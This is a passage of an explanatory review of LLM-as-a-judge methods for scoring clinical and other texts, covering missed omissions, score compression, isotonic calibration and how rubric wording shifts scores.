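| MedExpert, checklist | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

All the values lie between 0.49 and 0.66, and guessing would give 0.5. Medical training didn't help OpenBioLLM, which mostly did worse than the general Llama model.

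Such a judge can't save clinicians much work. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, they would still have to read 90–92% of all answers, about as many as if they picked answers at random.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A clinician and a judge can also give similar scores for different reasons. In the study, both found an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy incomplete and scored it similarly. The clinician faulted it for not warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge faulted it for omitting advice on when to stop exercising and a list of conditions, such as preeclampsia, that make lifting unsafe. If a program had rewritten the answer to address the judge's criticisms, the warning about falling weights would still have been missing.

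DeLucia and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini compare the judge's reasons with the clinician's in 8,725 cases where both gave the verdict "incomplete". The judge had found all or nearly all of the clinician's omissions in 24.6% of cases, some of them in 45.2%, and none in 30.2%. The comparison did not penalize the judge for listing extra omissions, so it was a lenient test.

When the judge and clinician disagreed, the judge more often called an incomplete answer complete (8,759 verdicts) than a complete answer incomplete (3,440). For 49–77% of the incomplete answers the judge missed, depending on the rubric, its output showed no sign of the clinician's concern. Of the false alarms, 50–81% were about gaps that the clinician considered inessential. So a stricter judge wouldn't solve the problem, because it would also flag more inessential gaps.

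### What the worked examples changed

Worked examples greatly improved another measure, F1. It combines precision (the share of flagged answers that really are incomplete) with recall (the share of incomplete answers that the judge flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With the five-point scale on HealthBench, the longer prompt raised Llama's F1 from 0.42 to 0.75. Recall rose from 0.27 to 0.68 and precision fell from 0.91 to 0.83, but AUC barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.64. The judge became stricter and flagged many more answers, but it got no better at distinguishing incomplete answers from complete ones.

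F1 rewards this because most of the HealthBench answers are incomplete. A program that flagged every answer without reading it would have a precision of 0.77, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.87 on HealthBench, where the best judge in the table got an F1 of 0.83. On MedExpert, the same program would get 0.51, and the best judge got 0.52.

AUC changed in some cases in DeLucia and colleagues' figures, although they say it stayed flat in all of them. On HealthBench, Llama's AUC with the three-point scale rose from 0.53 to 0.63, while GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58. By a rough calculation, the standard error of a single AUC is about 0.02 on HealthBench and 0.03 on MedExpert. Llama's gain is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though most of the changes on MedExpert could be.

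The examples may not have caused that gain, because the longer prompts also told the judge to search actively for missing information and to reason in four steps. The team didn't test these additions separately.

The longer prompt with the three-point scale helped judges find omissions more than it helped them assess the danger. Judging by their explanations, the share of missed cases in which the judge overlooked the omission entirely fell from 77% to 50%, but the share in which it noticed the omission and dismissed it as minor rose by 27 percentage points.

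### How far these results reach

For the "clinician" verdicts on HealthBench, physicians wrote the criteria and GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer met them. The checklist results there are circular because the judges repeated GPT-4.1's task with the same criteria. Their AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93 mainly measure agreement between models, and the team rightly sets them aside.

However, the analysis of reasons seems to include those checklist verdicts, although the paper says it excludes them. The four groups of verdicts total 27,135, but only 23,472 would remain without the checklist verdicts. The 24.6% figure is best read as a rough estimate, both for this reason and because it depends on GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges under test.

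The study also doesn't report how often two clinicians would list the same omissions. The doctors in the study by Moramarco and colleagues agreed poorly when they counted omissions, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary disagreement between experts. The judges weren't the strongest models available in 2026, and newer ones might do better.

Completeness should be easier to judge when the judge doesn't have to decide what matters. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on decisions about hospital patients, a judge checked answers against ready-made completeness criteria. Its agreement with clinicians was moderate (kappa 0.46).

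Omissions are also easier to check for in visit notes and summaries than in answers to patients, because the judge can compare the text with its source. Even so, in the German *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, gpt-oss-120b rated thoroughness about half a point too low on summaries of reports and a full point too low on summaries of nursing records. When judges picked the more complete of two discharge summaries, their chance-corrected agreement with the experts was between −0.06 and 0.39, compared with 0.51 among the experts.

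## Why do the scores bunch together, and can that be corrected?

On German hospital summaries, the same judge model rated accuracy too high and thoroughness too low. Such errors can shift every rating by the same amount or squeeze good and bad texts into the same few ratings. Adding a constant corrects a uniform shift, but it can't distinguish between texts that received the same rating.

### Shifted, squeezed or stuck at the top

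A severe judge rates every text too low, and a lenient judge rates every text too high. A judge with central tendency avoids the ends of the scale, so poor texts score too high and excellent ones too low. At a ceiling, most texts get the top rating or something close to it. Here is how three such judges might rate four invented notes:

| | Note A | Note B | Note C | Note D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
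| Clinicians | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Severe judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge with central tendency | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Judge at the ceiling | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The usual statistics detect different patterns. The slope in the last column is how much the judge's rating rises, on average, when the clinicians' rating rises by one point.

| | Rank correlation | ICC | Mean error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
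| Severe judge | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.0 |
| Judge with central tendency | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.4 |
| Judge at the ceiling | 0.77 | 0.69 | +1.25 | 0.3 |

Neither rank correlation nor MedHELM's version of the ICC, used here without standardizing, detects severity. Mean error does detect severity, but it doesn't detect central tendency, because the extra point for note A cancels the lost point for note D. Rank correlation falls for the other two judges only because their ratings contain ties. To tell central tendency from a ceiling, a team has to look at the errors on poor and excellent texts separately.

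Scores that bunch at the top of the scale can also be correct. If a judge gives every note a 5 and clinicians would do the same, the notes are too similar in quality for this scale to distinguish.

### Severity varies by judge and by dimension

An early example comes from Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Comparative Analysis of Prostate Cancer In-Basket Messages*. They collected 158 messages from prostate cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic, each with the care team's reply, and had RadOnc-GPT, a system built on GPT-4o, write a second reply. Clinicians and two judge models rated all the replies from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them. The average ratings for RadOnc-GPT's replies were:

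| | Clinicians | GPT-4o | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.55 | 3.89 | 3.23 |
| Correctness | 4.32 | 4.89 | 4.23 |
| Clarity | 4.89 | 4.82 | 4.31 |
| Empathy | 4.71 | 4.11 | 3.28 |

GPT-4o scored completeness too low and correctness too high. Gemini scored completeness more than a point too low, but its correctness scores were close to the clinicians'. Applying a single correction to all of a judge's scores would therefore make them less accurate on some dimensions.

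Even a separate correction for each dimension would not have been enough, because the gap between GPT-4o and the clinicians also depended on who wrote the reply. GPT-4o rated completeness 0.66 points lower than the clinicians did for RadOnc-GPT's replies, but 1.27 points lower for the care team's. The clinicians found the care team's replies slightly more complete (4.65 against 4.55), while both judges rated RadOnc-GPT's clearly higher. The same reversal occurred for correctness. Self-preference might explain GPT-4o's ratings, though Gemini also favored RadOnc-GPT.

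The direction of the error is hard to predict. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) notes that AI scorers in clinical studies have tended to give higher scores than people, whereas these two judges mostly gave lower ones.

A judge can be very severe without this affecting how well its scores correlate with human scores. Sunkavalli found that 12 judges' scores for Portuguese essays had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56. But on the exam's scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 points below.

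### Ratings pulled towards the middle

The most detailed clinical evidence of central tendency comes from images, not text. In the Clock Drawing Test, which helps screen for cognitive impairment, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven and a rater scores it from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Claude families score 597 drawings, about 100 at each level.

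GPT-5 was the most accurate of these models, and 92% of its scores were within one point of the human score. But it gave 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0 a score of 1, and 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5 a score of 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 3 of those 100 a score of 5. The same pattern appeared in a separate set of drawings from Thailand.

Any imperfect rater would show some of this pull towards the middle, because an error at the end of the scale can only go inwards. A vision model trained on these drawings erred towards the middle on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. The difference is statistically significant but much smaller than GPT-5's errors at the ends of the scale might suggest.

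Zhang and colleagues also point out that GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 that deserved a 5. They take this as a sign that GPT-5 can use the top score but tends to avoid it. It seems more likely that GPT-5 could not tell a 4 from a 5, because if it were only avoiding the top score, its few 5s should have gone mostly to the best drawings. Avoidance is more plausible at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved it and to only two that deserved a 1.

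Noise in the human ratings can also look like central tendency. If a clinician mistakenly gives a decent note a 1, a fair judge will rate it higher and so appear to avoid low ratings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of essays, found slopes of 0.29 to 0.44 for the judges against human ratings, which looks like severe compression. But the slope between one human rater and another was only 0.50, so the judges compressed the scale much less than a comparison with a perfect slope of 1 would suggest.

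Sunkavalli avoided this problem by sorting English essays by one person's scores and measuring the judges' errors against a second person's. Compression remained on two of the four sets of essays, disappeared on another and was reversed on the last. A similar check on clinical notes would need two clinicians to score each note independently.

### Which causes have evidence?

Some scores bunch near the top because the texts are good and contain few errors, though this can't explain why judges avoid the bottom of a scale. The clinicians in the study by Hao and colleagues gave both sets of replies an average of 4.89 for clarity, so there was little for a judge to mark down. MedHELM's clarity ratings averaged 4.87, and the notes may have been that clear.

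**Vague anchors.** The clock-drawing prompt had a short label for each of the six levels, such as "severely distorted" for 1 and "moderately distorted" for 2, and the judges still avoided the ends of the scale. Zhang and colleagues then gave GPT-5 five scored drawings for each level as examples, 30 in all. In a separate test, they removed the clinical terms from the prompt, in case medical language was making the model cautious.

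| Prompt | Deserved 0, got 0 | Deserved 5, got 5 | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35% | 22% | 0.67 |
| With 30 examples | 41% | 52% | 0.56 |
| Without clinical terms | 37% | 5% | 0.82 |

The examples helped a lot at the top of the scale and little at the bottom, so vaguely defined score levels are probably part of the cause of the bunching. Removing the clinical terms made the scores worse, which is good evidence that medical caution isn't the explanation.

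Taking the judge's most likely token as the score causes many ties, as Wang and colleagues showed in a comparison on chat answers. But it doesn't explain why a judge gives 4 a higher probability than 5 for an excellent note.

**Training towards agreeable answers.** Developers train language models on people's preferences between answers. This could make a judge generous, or it could pass on people's reluctance to use extreme ratings, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Both ideas are conjecture, and testing them would require comparing the same model before and after that training. Generosity also doesn't fit well with Gemini's 3.23 for completeness.

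### Changing the scale or the question

Every level is worth describing so that clinicians can see what a 2 means, but judge models don't rely on the descriptions alone. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels without changing their descriptions, and this affected every judge to some extent.

A longer scale gives a judge more ratings to choose from. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested this on pairs of general chat answers. Twelve judges rated each answer separately, on a scale from 1 to 5 and again from 1 to 10. Several judges gave averages of 7 to 8 out of 10 even to the worse answers. The table shows how often two of the judges put a pair in the same order as GPT-4 did:

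| Judge and scale | Same order | Tie | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

With the longer scale, Llama ordered more pairs correctly but also made more mistakes. InternLM's ties mostly became guesses, with almost as many pairs in the wrong order as in the right one. More levels help only if the judge can tell the texts apart. Li and colleagues tried three scales on general benchmarks and found the weakest agreement with people on the scale from 0 to 10.

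Expected scores, which average the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, break ties without changing the scale. Girrbach and colleagues found that they raised a judge's average accuracy on pairs by up to 5 percentage points compared with ratings from 1 to 10. But they don't undo central tendency. An expected score reaches 5 only if the judge puts all its probability on 5, so any uncertainty about an excellent note pulls its score down. Averaging a jury's ratings has the same effect.

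Comparing texts in pairs removes the scale. The judge sees two notes and picks the better one, so it can't give both a 4. Judges may favour whichever text comes first, so researchers often run each comparison in both orders. Comparing every pair of 50 notes this way takes 2,450 comparisons instead of 50 ratings. The result is also only relative, so the better of two notes may still contain a dangerous dose.

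### Isotonic calibration in five notes

Calibration converts the judge's scores into the ratings that clinicians would probably give, without changing the judge. It needs a sample of texts that both the judge and clinicians have rated. Isotonic regression, a common method, finds the conversion that best fits this sample while ensuring that a higher judge score never converts to a lower rating.

Take five notes, sorted by the jury's score:

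| Note | Jury's score | Clinicians' rating | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2.0 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 3.0 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 4.0 | 5 | 5 |

The method works through the clinicians' ratings from top to bottom and looks for places where they fall:

1. From A to B, the rating rises from 3 to 5, which the rule allows.
2. From B to C, it falls from 5 to 4. The method replaces both ratings with their average, 4.5.
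3. D's rating of 3 is lower than 4.5, so D joins the group. The average of 5, 4 and 3 is 4.
4. E's rating of 5 is higher than 4, so it stays as it is.

No other sequence that obeys the rule has a smaller total squared error. A new note with a jury score of 3.5 falls halfway between D and E, so it gets 4.5.

The calibrated scores average 4, the same as the clinicians' ratings, while the jury's scores averaged 2.5. The method always makes these averages match on the texts used to fit it, as *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes, so the mean error on those texts is always removed. A fair test therefore needs other texts. Five-fold cross-validation provides them by splitting the sample into five parts and calibrating each part with a curve fitted to the other four.

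### The hospital diagnosis jury

*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) tested judge models on 300 cases from a public hospital in South Africa. Panels of two specialists agreed on a reference diagnosis for each case. A jury of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 then compared 3,334 diagnoses by ward doctors and language models with the panels'. The jury rated them from 1 to 5 for the diagnosis itself, the differential diagnosis (the list of possible conditions at admission), the clinical reasoning and patient safety.

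The evidence about calibration comes only from the 330 of these diagnoses that the panels rated. The team fitted a separate curve for each judge on each kind of rating, 12 in all, and checked them with five-fold cross-validation. The table shows the jury's results before and after calibration. The typical error is the root mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight.

| | Mean error | Typical error | Rank correlation | Weighted kappa |
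|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | −0.89 → 0.00 | 1.40 → 1.00 | 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.44 → 0.54 |
| Differential diagnosis | −1.27 → 0.00 | 1.70 → 1.14 | 0.52 → 0.50 | 0.22 → 0.39 |
| Reasoning | −1.00 → 0.00 | 1.50 → 1.05 | 0.66 → 0.63 | 0.40 → 0.50 |
| Patient safety | −0.93 → 0.00 | 1.70 → 1.33 | 0.52 → 0.51 | 0.33 → 0.36 |

The jury's ratings were about a point too low, and calibration corrected that. Most of the improvement came from raising every rating by the same amount. Adding 0.89 to each diagnosis rating would have reduced the typical error to about 1.04, almost as low as the 1.00 from isotonic regression. For patient safety, a constant shift would have given a typical error of 1.39, compared with 1.33 from isotonic regression.

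Sunkavalli reached a similar result with essays. Without calibration, the judges' typical error was 191 points out of 1,000. Correcting each judge's average using 10 human-scored essays reduced it to 167, and using 100 reduced it to 160. Quantile matching did worse, at 178. This method maps a judge's median score to the human median and does the same for the other quantiles. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) argues for a version of it because it treats ratings as ordinal. Quantile matching also restores the spread of the scores, but on Sunkavalli's essays it fitted chance features of the sample.

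The hospital curves may not suit every new diagnosis. The panels' sample covered 23 models but included no diagnoses from four of the ten models in the final comparison, among them GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. If the jury is less severe with those four, their calibrated scores will be too high. In the companion paper, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) explain that they chose 161 of the 300 cases because the ward doctors and the models disagreed most on them. They report that their results were stable across these cases and the randomly chosen ones, which is reassuring about the choice of cases but not about the four models missing from the sample.

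A curve also applies to only one version of a judge. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the average essay score fell by 133 points. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study.

The hospital jury's severity helped it avoid overrating the safety of dangerous diagnoses. Of the diagnoses that the panels considered dangerous, the jury rated 4.2% at least three points safer than the panels did. A second group of human panels did so for 16.7%, though they had rated far fewer diagnoses. These figures come from uncalibrated scores, and calibration raised the safety ratings by nearly a point on average. The error rate therefore needs measuring again before anyone uses the calibrated ratings to screen out dangerous diagnoses.

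### What calibration can't recover

Calibration changes the score that a rating converts to, but two texts with the same rating still get the same score. If a judge gives every note a 5 for clarity, calibration can turn those 5s into 4.3s but can't show which note is clearest. When GPT-5 scored clock drawings, the ones it gave a 5 included 26 that deserved a 4 and 22 that deserved a 5. Isotonic regression would give all of them about 4.5 at most, so no drawing could score 5 any more.

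Isotonic regression can even create ties. In the example with five notes, the jury gave B, C and D different scores, and their calibrated scores are all 4. This is sensible when the jury ranked the three notes in the wrong order, but it leaves fewer distinct scores.

Separating texts with the same rating requires information beyond the rating itself. *Causal Judge Evaluation* adds answer length to the calibration because judges often favour long answers regardless of quality. Adding it improved the ranking. Expected scores and pairwise comparisons also provide new information, because they use the judge again instead of relabelling the ratings it has already given.

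These limits matter most when a score decides whether a text passes. One of the most severe judges in Sunkavalli's study wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600. Calibrating its average with 100 essays reduced that to 10% but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

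## How much does the wording of the rubric change the score?

A calibration curve applies only to one judge with one prompt, because rewording the rubric can change the scores. Some rewordings should change them. If a team redefines completeness as "leaves out nothing whose absence could cause harm", a note's rating might fall from 5 to 2, and both ratings could be right. But if the team only replaces "all the important details" with "every important detail", the rating should stay the same.

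| Change | Example | Should the rating change? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Is the note clear?" becomes "Is the note easy to understand?" | No |
| Order of dimensions | Completeness comes before accuracy | No |
| Order of scale points | The descriptions run from 5 down to 1 | No |
| Labels | The letters A to E replace the numbers 5 to 1 | No |
| Role | "Medical expert" becomes "experienced physician" | No |
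| Output format | The judge replies in plain text instead of JSON | No |
| Scored example | The prompt gains a sample note with its correct rating | No, if the rubric already defines that rating |
| Definition | Completeness becomes the absence of harmful omissions | Yes |
| Intended reader | Clarity for a patient replaces clarity for a clinician | Yes |
| Top mark | A 5 now requires a follow-up plan | Yes |

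A judge can also fail to change its verdict when the criterion changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations and kept the answers the same. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma answers and 32.2% of those with LLaMA answers. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, since an answer that never mentions ibuprofen meets neither "recommends ibuprofen" nor "advises against ibuprofen". Still, the rates are low enough to suggest that the criterion often had little effect on the verdict.

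### Order, labels and scored examples

The main evidence on scale order and labels isn't clinical. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five judge models rate general answers from 1 to 5, then changed how the prompt presented the scale. The table shows two judges' results on 2,780 answers that people had also rated:

| Change to the scale | GPT-4o: ratings changed | GPT-4o: correlation with people | Qwen3-8B: ratings changed | Qwen3-8B: correlation with people |
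|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.57 | – | 0.51 |
| From 5 down to 1 | 24% | 0.58 | 46% | 0.52 |
| Random order | 23% | 0.59 | 35% | 0.48 |
| Letters | 18% | 0.56 | 31% | 0.48 |
| Roman numerals | 17% | 0.58 | 33% | 0.48 |

About a fifth of GPT-4o's ratings changed when the rubric was reworded, usually by one point, but its agreement with people stayed almost the same. The team didn't compare these changes with repeated runs of an identical prompt, so some of them may be ordinary noise.

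Adding a reference answer with a score of 5 changed 46% of GPT-4o's ratings and improved agreement with people, probably because the reference gave the judge new information. References with scores from 1 to 4 were riskier because several judges then tended to give scores close to the reference's. A sample visit note with a score of 3 might therefore lead a judge to score other notes closer to 3.

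The order of the criteria within one prompt can also change the score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports a significant effect, again outside medicine.

Processing the scores afterwards may reduce the effect of the rubric's wording. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) compared a standard rubric with a paraphrase and a version that listed the criteria in reverse order. Weighted kappa stayed fairly stable for a method that turns the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and then adjusts the distribution of scores. It tended to shift more for methods that relied directly on the original rubric text.

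### Paraphrases

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested paraphrased judge prompts on general tasks such as chat, question answering and summarization. Claude 3 Opus wrote four paraphrases of each prompt. People rated how closely each pair of prompts described the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. Five judge models scored the same texts with every version of the prompt at a temperature close to 0.

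The team measured agreement between the wordings with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters. Five runs of the same prompt gave 0.89, while the five wordings averaged 0.40 in the main results. Agreement was higher when judges checked answers against evidence (0.69) than when they rated open-ended quality from 1 to 10 (0.28). Ten human annotators who worked from the same wordings reached 0.80.

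This looks less alarming given that repeating an identical prompt at a temperature of 0.7 gave a kappa of only 0.39, so rewording at a temperature near 0 caused about as much disagreement as ordinary random sampling. Fleiss' kappa also ignores the size of a disagreement, so a 4 and a 5 count as no closer than a 1 and a 5. On three collections with human ratings, the judge's correlation with those ratings was at most 0.02 higher with the best wording than with the original.

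Rewording could still change which model came first. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models on several tasks, using 100 samples for each. When judges rated the correctness of short answers, models' positions changed in 43% of comparisons between wordings, but on one set of conversations the positions never changed. This may depend on how close the models' scores were, since a small shift can reorder models that are nearly tied.

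Combining scores from several wordings of the rubric improved agreement with human ratings. On one collection, the average over five wordings had a correlation of 0.54 with human ratings. Keeping only scores that more than half of the wordings produced gave a correlation of 0.63, but this rule drops texts with no majority score, which are probably the hardest to score. Subasic and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from judging each text several times rather than from varying the wording.

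### Telling the judge to be an expert

*How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses conversations in which 21 medical students in Germany each interviewed four fictional patients. Two people with medical expertise rated the students' clinical reasoning on eight items from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini rated the same conversations with a regular prompt and with one that told them to act as a rater with medical expertise.

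The people's average rating was 3.19. The models' averages, calculated from the study's regression, were all higher:

| Prompt and temperature | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, 0.2 | 3.52 | 3.29 |
| Expert, 0.2 | 3.80 | 3.43 |
| Regular, 0.7 | 3.79 | 3.30 |
| Expert, 0.7 | 3.92 | 3.44 |

The expert prompt made both models more lenient and moved their average scores further from the human raters' averages. It also added a definition of clinical decision-making, so the expert role may not be the only cause. The choice of model affected agreement with the human raters more than the prompt did. GPT-4o's ICC with the human raters was between 0.41 and 0.57, while GPT-4o mini's stayed below 0.20. The ICC between the two human raters was 0.45.

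This study had only 21 students and one version of the expert prompt, so it can't show that a role like the one in MedHELM's prompt is harmful, but it gives no reason to expect that such a role helps.

### The diabetes study

The most detailed clinical evidence comes from *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, which covers drug treatment for type 2 diabetes. Four open models each wrote two recommendations for each of 16 invented patients, one from the patient's details alone and one with reference documents drawn from American diabetes guidelines and Korean insurance rules. The same four models then judged all 128 recommendations on seven questions, including dosing, adverse effects and cost.

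The judges used two scoring protocols:

- **With a patient-specific rubric,** the judge received a list of the decisions that a good recommendation for that patient should contain. It gave each one 0 (absent or contradicted), 1 (partly addressed) or 2 (fully addressed). A program divided the total by the maximum and multiplied by 100, so marks of 2, 2, 1, 0 and 1 would give 60.
- **Without a patient-specific rubric,** the judge gave each question a score from 0 to 100. It had general descriptions of the score bands but had to rely on its own knowledge to decide what the patient needed.

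The team also varied the judge's strictness, its method of reasoning and the order of the prompt's seven sections. The three methods were a direct score, a five-step clinical audit and three internal judges with a safety veto. The team ran every combination three times at a temperature of 0.7, which produced 580,608 scores.

Average scores on the seven questions were between 74 and 78 without the patient-specific rubric, and between 27 and 66 with it. For each factor, the next table gives the largest difference between the averages and a rough estimate of how much of the variation in scores the factor explains. The estimates come from the study's published averages and standard deviations.

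| Factor | Difference without rubric | Share without rubric | Difference with rubric | Share with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference documents for the writer | 13.5 points | 23% | 47.8 points | 63% |
| Judge model | 12.9 points | 12% | 12.5 points | 3% |
| Strictness | 2.1 points | 0.4% | 6.5 points | 0.7% |
| Method of reasoning | 0.2 points | Under 0.1% | 1.1 points | Under 0.1% |

The last three rows use averages over all seven questions, so they understate any effect that changes direction from one question to another.

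Without the rubric, replacing the judge could change a score about as much as giving the writer reference documents. With the rubric, the documents affected the score nearly four times as much as the choice of judge. Gemma-4 was the most lenient judge without the rubric and the strictest with it, so a leniency correction based on grading one way would make its scores worse when grading the other way.

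The strictness instruction changes the grading standard. The strict version required an explicit patient-specific detail, an appropriate action and a next step for a full mark, while the lenient version accepted details that the recommendation only implied. Scores should therefore fall under the strict version, and they fell further when the judge had a detailed rubric.

The study's own variance shares cover only patients, section order and repeats, after removing the effects of the other factors. Patients account for 2% to 11% of the variance. Section order and repeats each account for 4% or less on six of the seven questions, but 22% each on treatment adherence. The 22% is probably a statistical artefact, because it would mean that the average scores for the three orders typically differed by 10 points or more, and a direct comparison found differences of only a few points. On four questions,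 order and repeats also have exactly the same estimated variance, which suggests that the statistical model couldn't separate them.

The team recommends giving judges a patient-specific rubric and keeping the prompt sections in a fixed order. Fixing the order is sensible, but the result doesn't show where the scoring rules should go, because the paper gives two conflicting descriptions of the order with the largest effect. One puts the rules near the start and the other puts them last.

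The 63% is weaker evidence for the rubric than it appears. The rubrics and the reference documents contain the same clinical criteria, so a model that read the documents had in effect seen what the judge would look for. The two protocols also differ in how the judge produces its score, and the team acknowledges that it can't distinguish the effect of this difference from that of the rubric's content. No clinicians scored the recommendations, so the study shows that the rubric separates them more sharply but not that its scores are more accurate.

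### Simple and elaborate prompts

If one wording can mislead a judge, a more elaborate prompt might seem safer. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared five ways to present a rubric:

- **Single rubric:** the judge receives the experts' rubric in one prompt.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric with a role, more detailed rules and examples.
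- **List of items:** the judge checks each item in a separate call.
- **Decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into weighted subcriteria.
- **Prompt optimization:** a program searches for the wording with the lowest error on artificial examples.

None of the four benchmarks is clinical. They cover school essays, responses to harmful requests, biology questions and attempts by AI agents to order DNA. The table gives GPT-4.1's average error against expert grades, as a fraction of the scale:

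| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Prompt optimization | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. Their headline result is an error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of older or smaller judge models. Those models also used a single rubric, so the result mainly shows that better models grade better. The comparison between methods relies on figures like those in the table. The single rubric was clearly better on harmful requests, but several methods performed about equally well on essays and biology.

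Some of the elaborate prompts may have malfunctioned. With optimized prompts, four different judges had the same error of 0.188 on DNA orders, which is what would happen if they gave almost every attempt the same score. This is a reason to check the distribution of scores after automatically rewriting a prompt.

Smaller judges sometimes did better when they checked items separately. On biology items, this lowered the error from 0.263 to 0.155 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 0.175 to 0.148 for GPT-4o mini, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse. Dev and colleagues suggest trying separate checks for small models or long lists, and comparing them with the single rubric first.

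### Different models react to different changes

Advice about prompts may not transfer from one judge to another. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) had three models mark 153 psychology essays from three British universities. Each model used 27 prompts that combined three levels of detail in the criteria, three amounts of information about typical marks, and three ways to reach a mark.

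The team calculated each prompt's typical error, then estimated how much of the variation in these errors each prompt feature explained. For Gemini 3 Flash, the detail in the criteria explained 57%. The way of reaching a mark explained 35% for GPT-5.4 and 32% for Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Opus 4.6, information about typical marks also explained 24%. With only 27 errors per model, the intervals are wide, and the one around GPT-5.4's 35% runs from 8% to 60%.

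These percentages describe differences between prompts. The prompt explained only 2.0% of the variation in the marks themselves for Gemini, 1.2% for Claude and 0.4% for GPT, because most of the variation came from the essays. A small shift can still matter when it raises every essay's mark or lowers every essay's mark.

At one university, the best combination of model and prompt for grading essays had a typical error of 5.8 marks, and the worst had 10.9. Giving every essay the average mark would have produced an error of about 7. The best combination used Gemini and the worst used Claude, so the gap isn't due to wording alone. Corsi and colleagues also picked the best and worst combinations using the same essays on which they measured the errors, which exaggerates the difference. These results come from essays, but they are a good reason to retest clinical prompts whenever the judge changes.

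### How to audit the wording

An audit measures how much equivalent wordings change the scores in a particular setting:

1. Write about five versions of the rubric that differ only in wording, order or labels. Clinicians who didn't write them should check that no version would change how they grade.
2. Score the same notes from every system with every version, at least twice, using the settings planned for real use.
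3. Split the variance in the scores into parts due to the text, the wording and repetition.
4. Calculate the gap between the systems separately for each wording.

Here is an invented example with two systems, two visits and three wordings. Each figure is the average of two composite scores that differ by 0.2:

| Note | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X, visit 1 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
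| System X, visit 2 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| System Y, visit 1 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| System Y, visit 2 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| **Average** | **3.55** | **3.75** | **3.95** | **3.75** |

The repeat variance is 0.2² / 2 = 0.02. The variance of the four note averages is 0.3367, and the variance of the three wording averages is 0.04. Both include a little leftover variation, which must be subtracted.

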